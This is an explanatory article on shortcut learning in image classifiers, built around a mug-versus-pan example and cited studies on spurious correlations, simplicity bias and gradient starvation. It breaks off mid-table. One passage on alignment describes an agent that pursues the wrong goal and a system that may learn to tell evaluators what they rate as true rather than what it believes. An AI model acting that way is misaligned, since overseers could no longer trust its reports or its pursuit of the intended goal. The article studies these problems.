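# Classifiers and autoencoders that rely on one correlated cue: how to predict, test and repair the failure

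## The problem, its terms and a worked example

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels that people have given to a set of example pictures. More than one sorting rule usually fits those labels, and the program may learn one that the developer did not intend. For example, a classifier meant to recognise objects by their shape may instead rely on their material or background, and then make mistakes when the same objects appear in other materials or places. Researchers call this fault shortcut learning, and they call the accidental link between the material or background and the label a spurious correlation.

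### Mugs and pans

Suppose a shop wants to train software to tell mugs from pans using 1,000 labelled photographs. Of these, 500 show mugs (475 ceramic and 25 metal) and 500 show pans (475 metal and 25 ceramic).

A *cue* is any property of a photograph from which one could guess the label, such as material, shape, colour or background. The *intended property* is the one that the label should track, in this case the form that makes something a mug. Material is a *correlated cue*: it accompanies the label in these photographs but does not define the category, because a steel mug is still a mug. (For categories less clear-cut than mugs, causal diagrams help to decide which property counts.)

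The rule "ceramic means mug, metal means pan" gets 475 mugs and 475 pans right, or 95% of the 1,000 photographs. On photographs where material and category are unrelated, so that half the mugs are metal and half the pans are ceramic, it scores 50%, the same as chance. If the shop moves to steel camping mugs and ceramic oven pans, so that 95% of the mugs are metal and 95% of the pans are ceramic, the score falls to 5%. A metal mug or a ceramic pan is a *conflict example*, an input whose correlated cue points to the wrong label. The rule scores 0% on conflict examples in all three collections, and its overall score differs only because their share differs.

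A second rule uses shape. It also makes mistakes, because other objects sometimes block the handle and some pans look like bowls, but it is right 92% of the time regardless of the material.

| Photographs | Share of conflict examples | Material rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 5% | 95% | 92% |
| Material and category unrelated | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Link reversed | 95% | 5% | 92% |
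| Conflict examples only | 100% | 0% | 92% |

*Ordinary training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss is a number that grows with the error of an answer. It ignores which kinds of photograph the errors fall on. Of these two rules, it would choose material, which makes 50 errors against 80 for shape. Combining the rules does not help. Both are right on 874 photographs and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 122, where material is right 76 times and shape 46 times, so following material whenever they disagree gives the best average.

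*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) proves the general version of this arithmetic. The model has two yes-or-no cues, one with a fixed reliability and one whose reliability varies between data sets, and a standard linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The classifier switches to the varying cue exactly when that cue is the more reliable of the two in training. For the mugs and pans the threshold is 92%, so if the material had matched the label in 900 photographs instead of 950, the classifier would have followed shape. The switch does no harm in a shop whose stock stays the same. It lowers accuracy where the material's reliability drops below 92%, and the classifier does worse than chance where it drops below 50%.

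Li also considers the case in which the stable cue is perfect. The classifier still gives the other cue some weight, but never enough to change an answer. So a correlation in the training data does not prove that a model's answers depend on it. Even if they do, the model may not fail in a given place. Li's result covers two binary cues with independent errors, and a deep network may rely more on a cue for other reasons, such as how easy it is to learn.

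A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a correlated cue, scores well on data like the training data and fails when the correlation changes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, deliberately produced one with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% possible from shape alone. A classifier that used only colour would have scored 85% on the training sets and 10% on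 the test set, so the first network relied mostly, but not entirely, on colour.

To see such a fault, one has to split the scores by group. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a cue value, so the shop has four: ceramic mugs, metal mugs, ceramic pans and metal pans. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, which is 0% for the material rule and 92% for the shape rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on a data set called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land, the same split as for the mugs and pans. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a common image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images (weighted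 to match the training mix) and 60.0% on its worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored 0% on that group, so this network, too, combined the cues.

If the shop had thrown out its 50 conflict examples and kept only its 475 photographs of ceramic mugs and 475 of metal pans, the material rule would score 100% in training. This case, in which the training data contain no conflict examples, is called *complete correlation*.

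### Encoders, autoencoders and linear heads

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The *encoder* turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, the *representation*. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and its representation might have 64. The second part, often a *linear head*, multiplies each of the 64 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as a mug if the sum is above zero and as a pan if it is below. Training usually adjusts both parts together, but a researcher can also freeze the encoder and train only a new linear head. That head is also called a *linear probe*, because its accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the representation can distinguish the classes.

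An *autoencoder* learns without labels. Its encoder compresses the photograph into a representation, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the photograph from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, typically measured pixel by pixel. The representation is too small to hold everything, a limit called the *bottleneck*, so the autoencoder must discard some information. It learns to discard whatever affects the copy's accuracy least, even if that information is needed to tell a mug from a pan.

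A developer can turn an autoencoder into a classifier by training a linear head on its representation with the 1,000 labelled photographs. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, list this as one way to make a model robust, reasoning that a representation learned without labels need not inherit an accidental link between label and material. The classifier can still fail in two ways. The bottleneck may have dropped the details of shape and kept the material, in which case no head can recover the shape and the encoder itself has to change. Or the representation may hold both, but the head, trained on the same lopsided photographs as before, relies on the material. A better head would then be enough.

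### Correlation shift

Any difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use is a distribution shift. The kind that matters for shortcuts is *correlation shift*, in which the link between label and cue changes. Write P for frequencies in training and Q for frequencies in use. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, hold two things fixed:

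Q(label) = P(label)

Q(image | label, cue) = P(image | label, cue)

That leaves one thing free to change:

Q(cue | label) ≠ P(cue | label)

In the shop, P(ceramic | mug) is 0.95. It becomes 0.50 when material and category are unrelated and 0.05 when the link reverses. The middle equation means that metal mugs in use look like the metal mugs in the training photographs, with the same sort of lighting and angles, and there are merely more of them. Multiplying out gives the whole distribution in use:

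Q(image, label) = P(label) × Σ P(image | label, cue) × Q(cue | label), summed over the values of the cue.

Only the last factor differs from training, so a fixed model's accuracy within each group stays the same under any correlation shift. Its overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the size of each group. For example, a model that is right on 99% of ceramic mugs and metal pans and on 60% of the conflict examples will score 97% on data like the training data, 79.5% on the balanced set and 62% on the reversed one. We can calculate the last two scores without running the tests. No such score can be lower than the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues rely on the same fact, since the hardest mixture of groups consists entirely of the worst group.

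Two other changes are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, which Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift, the cue takes a value that was absent from training. If glass mugs arrive, for example, P(glass) = 0 and Q(glass) > 0. The rule "ceramic means mug, metal means pan" does not cover glass, and the four group accuracies cannot predict accuracy on glass mugs. The second is a change in label frequencies. If the shop sells 900 mugs and 100 pans, and 95% of each are still made of their usual material, the material rule gets 855 mugs and 95 pans right, so its accuracy stays at 95%. The shortcut does no new harm because the link between material and category has not changed.

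Real data sets tend to combine these types of shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classify twelve data sets by type of shift and find three types in Waterbirds: the spurious correlation, unequal numbers of the two labels, and unequal numbers of the two backgrounds. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that the methods improved accuracy on weak groups only under some types of shift. Knowing which types a data set has therefore helps in choosing a remedy.

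### Why a held-out sample does not expose the fault

The usual check on a classifier is to test it on photographs set aside at random before training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. The paper distinguishes tests on data from the same source as the training data, like the usual check (i.i.d. tests, for "independent and identically distributed"), from tests on data that differ systematically from it (o.o.d., "out of distribution"). A rule that fits the training data but fails the i.i.d. test is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, and the intended solution passes both.

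Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues predicted the category: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position. A small, fully connected network scored well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the category, so it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues also cite earlier work on a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use the pneumonia rate there in its predictions.

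To check its classifier, the shop would set aside 200 photographs at random. The material would match the label in about 190 of them and conflict with it in about 10. The material rule would score about 95% and the shape rule about 92%, so the shortcut would rank first. A larger sample from the same source would only make this wrong ranking more certain. Someone who already suspected the material, and had a record of each object's material, could examine the conflict examples separately, but would have to judge by about ten pictures. If material and label were completely correlated, there would be no conflict examples. The training photographs cannot be used instead, because a large network can memorise them. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network that scored 60.0% on its worst group in the test had scored 100% on every group in training.

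The test therefore has to break the link on purpose. *When Listening Becomes Easier (2026)* does this for robots that act on spoken or written instructions. In its training data, certain visual cues accompany certain tasks. Its i.i.d. test keeps those pairings, and its o.o.d. test crosses them, so that the instruction calls for one task and the scene suggests another. Besides successes, the paper counts the episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests, which distinguishes a robot that follows the wrong cue from one that fails for other reasons. The mug and pan example does not allow that distinction directly, because with two categories every mistake on a metal mug is also the answer that the material suggests. The shape rule makes such mistakes 8% of the time for reasons unrelated to metal. In that example, the sign of a shortcut is a gap between accuracy on conflict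 examples and accuracy on the rest.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of the fault, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective (2026)* notes. It contrasts the definition by Geirhos and colleagues with a causal one, in which a shortcut is a feature whose link to the label is not causal and so becomes unreliable when the process behind the data changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection (2026)* gives a statistical definition, in which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature gives in training, but adds none in use. Material meets that condition on the balanced set. It does not strictly meet it on the reversed set, because material is informative again there, but in the opposite direction. The broader definition by Geirhos and colleagues covers both cases and suits practical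 testing better, but it does not specify which shifted data the model should handle.

People make that choice, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". This is why the problem interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Several rules fit the training data, but the developer meant only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers that human evaluators would rate as true,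 and both earn the same reward as long as the evaluators are right during training. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. Their theorem leaves open how often such training would produce an honest system anyway.

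## Deciding which property defines the category

Before the shop can test whether its classifier relies on the wrong property, someone has to decide which property is the right one. The 1,000 photographs are not enough to decide this. Soja (1987), in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, describes the same problem for a child who sees an adult point at a cup and say "cup". The word might mean a thing that holds liquid, a tool of a certain shape, kitchen equipment or "ceramic things", and pointing alone can't show which. The developer needs knowledge from outside the photographs about why material and category go together and whether one could change without the other.

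### Why material and category go together

In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. An *intervention* on material sets the material directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, as when a potter copies a steel pan in clay. At least three diagrams could describe the process that produced the shop's photographs.

category → material

Here manufacturers choose metal for a pan because a pan has to conduct heat. The potter's clay copy is still a pan, because its material doesn't determine its category. The correlation between pans and metal will probably last, because pans in other shops also have to conduct heat. It could still weaken if customers began to buy more pans for the oven, where ceramic works well.

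material ← supplier → category

Suppose instead that the shop buys from a pottery, which delivers 475 mugs and 25 pans, and from a metalworks, which delivers 475 pans and 25 mugs. The supplier then determines both what arrives and what it is made of. A mug from the pottery would still be a mug if it were remade in steel, but the correlation between material and category lasts only as long as the shop keeps the same suppliers. If the shop switched to a pottery that makes as many pans as mugs, 250 of the next 500 ceramic pieces would be pans. The material rule would then be right on 725 of 1,000 items instead of 950.

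category → photographed ← material

In this case the shop stocks 500 each of ceramic mugs, metal mugs, ceramic pans and metal pans. The photographer thinks ceramic mugs and metal pans look best, and photographs 475 of each but only 25 metal mugs and 25 ceramic pans. A mug remade in steel is still a mug, but it is less likely to be photographed. The correlation between material and category exists only in the photographs, so it disappears when the classifier has to sort the whole stock.

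All three diagrams produce the same counts, so the developer has to ask the shop which one is correct. Material is a correlated cue in all three, but how long a classifier that relies on it will keep working depends on which diagram is correct.

### Formal definitions

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, begins with a set of features, which may be raw pixels or properties such as wing colour. A task maps some of them, F_input, to others, F_target, which here is the label. Some of the input features, F_relevant, solve the task in the intended way. A function c measures how strongly two features are correlated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

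a correlation c(f, g) is spurious if f is an input feature outside F_relevant and g is in F_target.

A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, however strong that correlation is. This definition is slightly broader than the one used so far, because the model need not fail anywhere. The survey criticises an earlier definition that called a correlation spurious only if the feature was non-predictive, because that excludes correlations of exactly 1. Under the survey's definition, material would still be spurious even if the correlation were complete.

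The survey also separates *world-induced* correlations, which exist in the real distribution of things, from *sampling-induced* ones, which arise because the data set is a distorted sample of that distribution. The need for heat conduction causes a world-induced correlation, and the photographer's taste causes a sampling-induced one. The supplier could cause either kind, depending on where the classifier will be used. The correlation is world-induced if the classifier will only be used in this shop, but sampling-induced if other shops will use it too, because this shop's stock is then a skewed sample.

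In causal analysis, a *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. The supplier is a confounder. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the cue itself and would call material the confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this. The distinction matters in practice because a shortcut can exist without any confounder. The survey's example is a chain, A → B → C. A model can predict B from C as long as C follows B, but the prediction fails once somebody sets C directly. (The paper names B as the variable that somebody sets, which looks like a slip, since C would still follow B.) A shop whose pans are metal because pans must conduct heat has this structure, since the need to cook leads to a pan and the pan leads to metal. A classifier that infers "pan" from metal is inferring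 a cause from its effect, and it fails when a potter makes a pan from clay.

None of these definitions determines what belongs in F_relevant. The survey points out that a developer using its running example, the Waterbirds data set of bird pictures, might want to sort birds by habitat instead of by body. The background would then be relevant and the bird's features spurious, even though the pictures and the correlation would be the same.

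### The intervention criterion

One way to decide whether a cue defines the category is to imagine changing only that cue and ask whether someone who knows the category and what the label is for would change the label. If they wouldn't, the cue is not part of the definition. The survey applies this reasoning when it notes that a water background does not turn a landbird into a waterbird.

The metal mug is an easy case because the judge still says "mug" when we replace the ceramic with steel but keep the handle, size and opening. Everyday words for drinking vessels also apply across materials. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* notes that "cup" covers paper coffee cups and glass tumblers.

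If a glass tumbler melts and sets as a puddle, its shape changes but its material stays the same. The judge would withdraw the label "tumbler". In a plant that sorts waste for recycling, the judge would keep the label "glass" for the puddle but withdraw it from a perfect copy of the tumbler in clear plastic. Material is therefore the intended property there, and shape is a correlated cue. A classifier that recognised glass by the outline of bottles and tumblers would be taking a shortcut, and it would fail on broken pieces. The English word "glass" names both the vessel and the substance, so someone has to write down which meaning applies to a folder of pictures labelled "glass".

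A chocolate teapot is a harder case. The criterion says to keep everything else the same, but chocolate melts when someone pours in hot tea, so changing the material also removes the function. Whether it is still a teapot depends on whether form or function defines teapots, and people differ on that. Maugh (1998), in *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development*, reports experiments in which children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, although either of those could have served as a comb. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that adults use both shape and function to name objects but give priority to function. The purpose of the classifier can settle the question. Software that finds pictures of teapots for a catalogue should probably include the chocolate one, but software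 that picks out crockery for a café should not.

Other categories combine form and material so closely that the criterion gives no firm answer. Some people would call a stemmed plastic cup a wine glass and others would not. If judges disagree about an item, a test that counts the classifier's answer as an error measures disagreement with the test designer's opinion. It is safer to leave such items out or split the label in two.

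### How people draw the line

Since the criterion relies on human judges, it depends on how people choose between shape and material. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* recounts a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. They showed a three-year-old a blue wooden toy, U-shaped and about two inches across, and said, "This is a dax." Then they brought out seven more toys, some with the same shape in another size, some made of cloth or sponge, and some with the same size and texture but a different shape. Asked which were daxes, children chose by shape, and so did adults in later experiments. When other researchers repeated the test with a border collie, the dog chose by size in all ten trials, so the example alone did not determine the choice of shape.

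This preference, known as the shape bias, may partly result from how researchers test for it. Cimpian and Markman, in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, argue that the usual experiments force children to choose among simple objects shown in isolation. In their six experiments, the bias disappeared when the objects were more complex or appeared in context.

Children also use shape selectively, relying on it more for solid objects than for substances. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, taught made-up words to 24 two-year-olds and 24 children aged about two and a half. Some words referred to a solid object, such as a wooden pyramid, and the child chose between a pyramid of another material and pieces of the original wood. Other words referred to a substance that does not keep its shape, such as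 hand cream, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement. The two-year-olds picked the match in shape and number 89% of the time for solid objects and 32% for substances. The older children did so 91% and 16% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

In an earlier experiment, the objects had elaborate shapes and the substances lay in plain heaps, so the children might have attended to whatever was most striking. The researchers then used plain objects and elaborate piles, and the results hardly changed. The two-year-olds' choices also did not depend on how well they used the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some sand". Soja and colleagues conclude that children first judge what sort of thing they are looking at, and that this judgment determines which property they use to extend a new word.

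The property people use also depends on the question they are asked. In another experiment in Soja's thesis, children held a heavy object and had to predict which of two others would be heavy, and they chose by material. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarises findings by Landau and her colleagues that, by the age of three, children extend a new noun for an object by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. Yoshida and Smith, in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, found that three-year-olds stopped attending to shape when a noun they already knew named a category organised by another property, such as material. People therefore agree well enough on mugs to serve as judges, but their agreement depends on the kind of label, so it does not make shape the right property in general.

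### Features that people fail to see

A judge can only assess cues that somebody has pointed out. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested how well people find such cues by themselves. They trained people to sort artificial figures, made of coloured patches grouped into segments, into five categories. In the most telling version, the overall shape indicated the category in 80% of the training pictures, and the other 20% had no coherent shape. A second feature indicated the category in every training picture. Depending on the experiment, this feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, or the average size of the patches. Each experiment had 25 participants.

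The researchers then showed people new pictures that had both features, the two features in conflict, only the shape, or only the second feature. People did well whenever the shape was present, even when the second feature contradicted it. They averaged between 18% and 24% correct when only the second feature was present, no better than the 20% expected from guessing. In training, someone who relied on shape and guessed on the rest could expect to get about 84% correct, while someone who used the overlooked second feature could have got 100%. ResNet-50, a standard image network, relied almost entirely on the second, more predictive feature. It did so even after earlier training meant to make it prefer shape, and even when the researchers froze all of its layers but the last.

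Colour was an exception when it covered the whole figure. Of the 25 people, 13 used colour when it was as predictive as shape, and 18 did when it was more predictive. In a further experiment without any consistent shape, people scored 99% when the colour of the whole figure indicated the category, but only 21% when the colour of one segment did and 17% when a single patch did. Telling new participants which feature to look for, tripling the viewing time to three seconds and offering a larger bonus did not raise the two low scores above chance. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that limits of working memory may be responsible, since participants had to extract the right detail and remember which value went with which category.

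Nothing in these experiments made shape the correct answer. The labels fitted the second feature better, and the network that relied on it made no mistake by the standard of its training data. The shop's staff may look through the photographs and notice that most mugs are ceramic, but miss a small mark in one corner that predicts the label just as well.

### When ignoring the cue costs accuracy

A cue can lie outside the definition of a category and still carry information. For example, suppose a shadow on a chest X-ray is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 80% probability of pneumonia in a hospital where half of the X-rayed patients have it, but only 17% in a hospital where one in twenty does. Moving the patient to another hospital would neither cause nor cure pneumonia, so the hospital fails the intervention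 criterion. But a model that ignores the hospital has to give the same answer for the same shadow in both places, and will make more errors than necessary.

The objection is sound as long as the correlation holds in use. Recognising hospitals helped the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues cite until it was given scans from new ones. If the shop's stock stays the same, switching from the material rule to the shape rule adds 30 errors per 1,000 photographs. If material and category become unrelated, the switch prevents 420. Assuming that these are the only two possibilities, the material rule has the higher expected accuracy only if the shop is more than 93% sure that its stock will stay the same. A shop might be that confident if its correlation comes from the need to conduct heat, but it should not be if the correlation depends on two suppliers.

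Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. In the X-ray example, a model that relies on the hospital's identity will tend to miss pneumonia at hospitals where it is rare. One remedy is to have the model judge only the shadow, then use Bayes' rule to combine that judgment with the hospital's own pneumonia rate. The rate still improves the diagnosis, and staff can update it when it changes, but someone has to measure it.

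## Predicting which cue training will favour

A network may rely on material because material predicts the labels better than other cues do, in which case a perfect learner would rely on it too. Or it may rely on material because material is easier to learn than another cue that predicts the labels at least as well. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the best possible classifier would do with the same photographs.

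### The best possible answer

In the shop's training data, material is right 95% of the time and shape 92%. Assume that the two err independently within each category. The odds that material is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the odds for shape are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies independent odds, so their logarithms add. Since ln 19 = 2.94 and ln 11.5 = 2.44, the best classifier computes

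score = 2.94 × material + 2.44 × shape

where material is +1 for ceramic and −1 for metal, and shape is +1 for a mug-like outline and −1 for a pan-like one. A positive score means "mug".

A ceramic object with a mug-like outline scores 5.39, a 99.5% probability of being a mug. One with a pan-like outline scores 0.50, a 62% probability, so the answer is still "mug". The best classifier therefore uses material to choose the answer and shape to adjust its confidence. A network that calls a metal mug a pan has learned the correct solution to the task the shop set, and more photographs from the same source would not change that solution.

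A third independent cue could change the answer. If the object's size were right more than 62% of the time, size and shape together would outweigh material whenever both pointed the other way, so knowing the most reliable cue is not always enough to predict the answer.

If we swap the two figures, so that shape is right 95% of the time and material 92%, the best classifier follows shape whenever the two cues disagree. A network that still followed material would make avoidable errors, and the cues' reliability could not explain its preference. Several experiments have produced cases like this.

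### Simple cues and complex ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using a data set called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image joins a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph, one above the other. In one class the digit is always 0 and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is always 1 and the photograph shows a truck. Because the digit and the type of vehicle are perfectly correlated, a network could learn to predict the label from either half of the image.

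To find out which half the trained networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. With random digits, four common image networks did no better than guessing. With random photographs, their answers stayed the same, and so did their confidence. The photographs were not too hard to learn, because one of these networks reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to go on. (An autoencoder trained on the same images has a different task, since it must rebuild both halves.)

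In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit gave 100% accuracy and the photograph, in practice, 95.4%, so a network lost no accuracy by following the digit. Shah and colleagues' artificial data show networks choosing a simpler but less accurate cue. Each example was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one number gave the correct class 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers determined the class perfectly, but the values for the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a rule needed six thresholds. Networks trained on the banded numbers alone scored 100% on new examples. When the simple number was included, networks relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help.

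Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens in ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so such demonstrations use assembled images whose cues the researcher already knows. Longer training does not seem to help, at least on images of this kind. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a network trained on joined digits and photographs relied mainly on the digits, and its accuracy on shifted data did not rise in the later stages of training.

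*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compares more than two cues at once. Its method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people switch between sorting rules. In the training set all the cues agree, so each predicts the label perfectly. The test set contains every combination of cue values. Suppose the three classes in training are small red squares, medium-sized green triangles and large blue ellipses. A network shown a small blue triangle is using scale if it classifies it with the squares, shape if it classifies it with the triangles, and colour if it classifies it with the ellipses.

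The researchers applied this to a three-class task with simple drawn figures that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. They trained three types of network ten times each. All three relied on colour by far the most, and were nearly 100% accurate when colour defined the right answer. Two used only colour, and scored the 33% expected from guessing when another cue defined the answer. The third, a ResNet-20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not an available cue, the networks relied on scale. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although all three predicted the label equally well.

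To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the most they tried. This matches the order in which ResNet-20 used the cues. They also took networks that already relied on a given cue, disturbed their weights, retrained them and measured how large the disturbance had to be before they switched to another cue. By this measure colour again came first and orientation last, but shape was ahead of scale. The two measures give the same results for the most and least favoured cues, but can rank closely matched cues differently.

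### Predictivity and availability

A cue can also be easy to use because there is a lot of it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish *predictivity*, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label, from *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They built data from two hidden quantities and raised the availability of one by multiplying its contribution to the input. Since the best classifier may also make some use of a less reliable cue, they measured

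shortcut bias = network's reliance on the cue − best classifier's reliance on it

When both cues were 90% reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues then examined one such case, in which a cue that was 85% reliable was amplified 64 times relative to the other cue, which was 90% reliable. The bias towards the amplified cue grew as they added layers to the network. In a separate comparison, networks without non-linear units showed much less bias than networks with them.

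In another version of the test, each picture showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was one of the cues. ResNet-18 favoured the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This probably matters for the mugs, because material is visible over an object's whole surface, whereas a handle may cover only a small part of it.

Availability also affected results on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. When Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's reliability at 99% and raised the background's, the network's accuracy on conflict examples fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on those examples. This is good evidence that availability was a cause, because the researchers changed the background's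 appearance separately from its reliability.

In their theory, a wide two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A reliability of 95% corresponds to μ = 1.64, and 92% to μ = 1.41. So if shape were 95% reliable and material 92%, the network would still be more sensitive to material once material's amplification was more than about 17% higher than shape's.

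That figure indicates only which cue the network favours, not how strongly. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it may be too small to change an answer.

### How learning one cue slows the learning of another

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change would lower the loss. For a classifier with two categories, the standard loss on one example is

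loss = ln(1 + e^(−z))

where z is the score in favour of the right label. The example then pushes on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^z), which is also the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. An example that the classifier already gets right with confidence hardly pushes at all.

At the start of training on the 1,000 photographs, z = 0 and every photograph pushes with strength 0.5. Shape is right on 920 of them and wrong on 80, so the total push towards using shape is 0.5 × (920 − 80) = 420. Suppose the network can extract material early and gives it the weight 2.94 before it has learned anything about shape. On the 950 photographs where material is right, the push falls to 0.05. On the 50 conflict examples it rises to 0.95. Shape is right on 874 of the 950 and wrong on 76, and right on 46 of the 50 and wrong on 4. The total push towards shape is now

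0.05 × (874 − 76) + 0.95 × (46 − 4) = 39.9 + 39.9 = 79.8

The push from the training photographs has fallen by 81%, and half of what remains comes from 50 of them. A simple classifier with one weight for each cue would still eventually reach the best solution, because those 50 photographs keep pushing it. A large network can memorise them instead, as the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues apparently did, and then their push disappears too.

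If the shop throws out the conflict examples, nothing limits the weight on material. The gradient towards shape starts at 399 and falls to about 2 by the time the weight on material reaches 6. The network could still learn shape, but it has almost no gradient left to learn it from.

The name for this effect, *gradient starvation*, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave it a general definition, in which one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact in training. The proof assumes two categories and a network so wide that its output depends almost linearly on its weights (the neural tangent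 kernel approximation).

Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between the crescents, using both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could narrowly separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, even though the boundary ran very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) nor several standard ways to prevent overfitting restored the curved boundary.

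Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity (how reliably a feature predicts the label) with availability (how easily the model can extract it). The theory alone doesn't show which of the two a developer would need to change.

### Does it matter when the cue is reliable?

The order of training might matter if learning one cue early can hinder the learning of another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying artificial textures over pictures, with a different texture for each of ten object classes. They varied the share of early training images in which the texture matched the object, from 10% (chance) to 100%, then continued training on images whose texture strongly predicted the label. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on conflict examples,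 followed by the share of answers that matched the texture, both averaged over two networks with three runs each.

| Texture matches in early training | Before later training | After 1 pass through the later data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0% / 100% |
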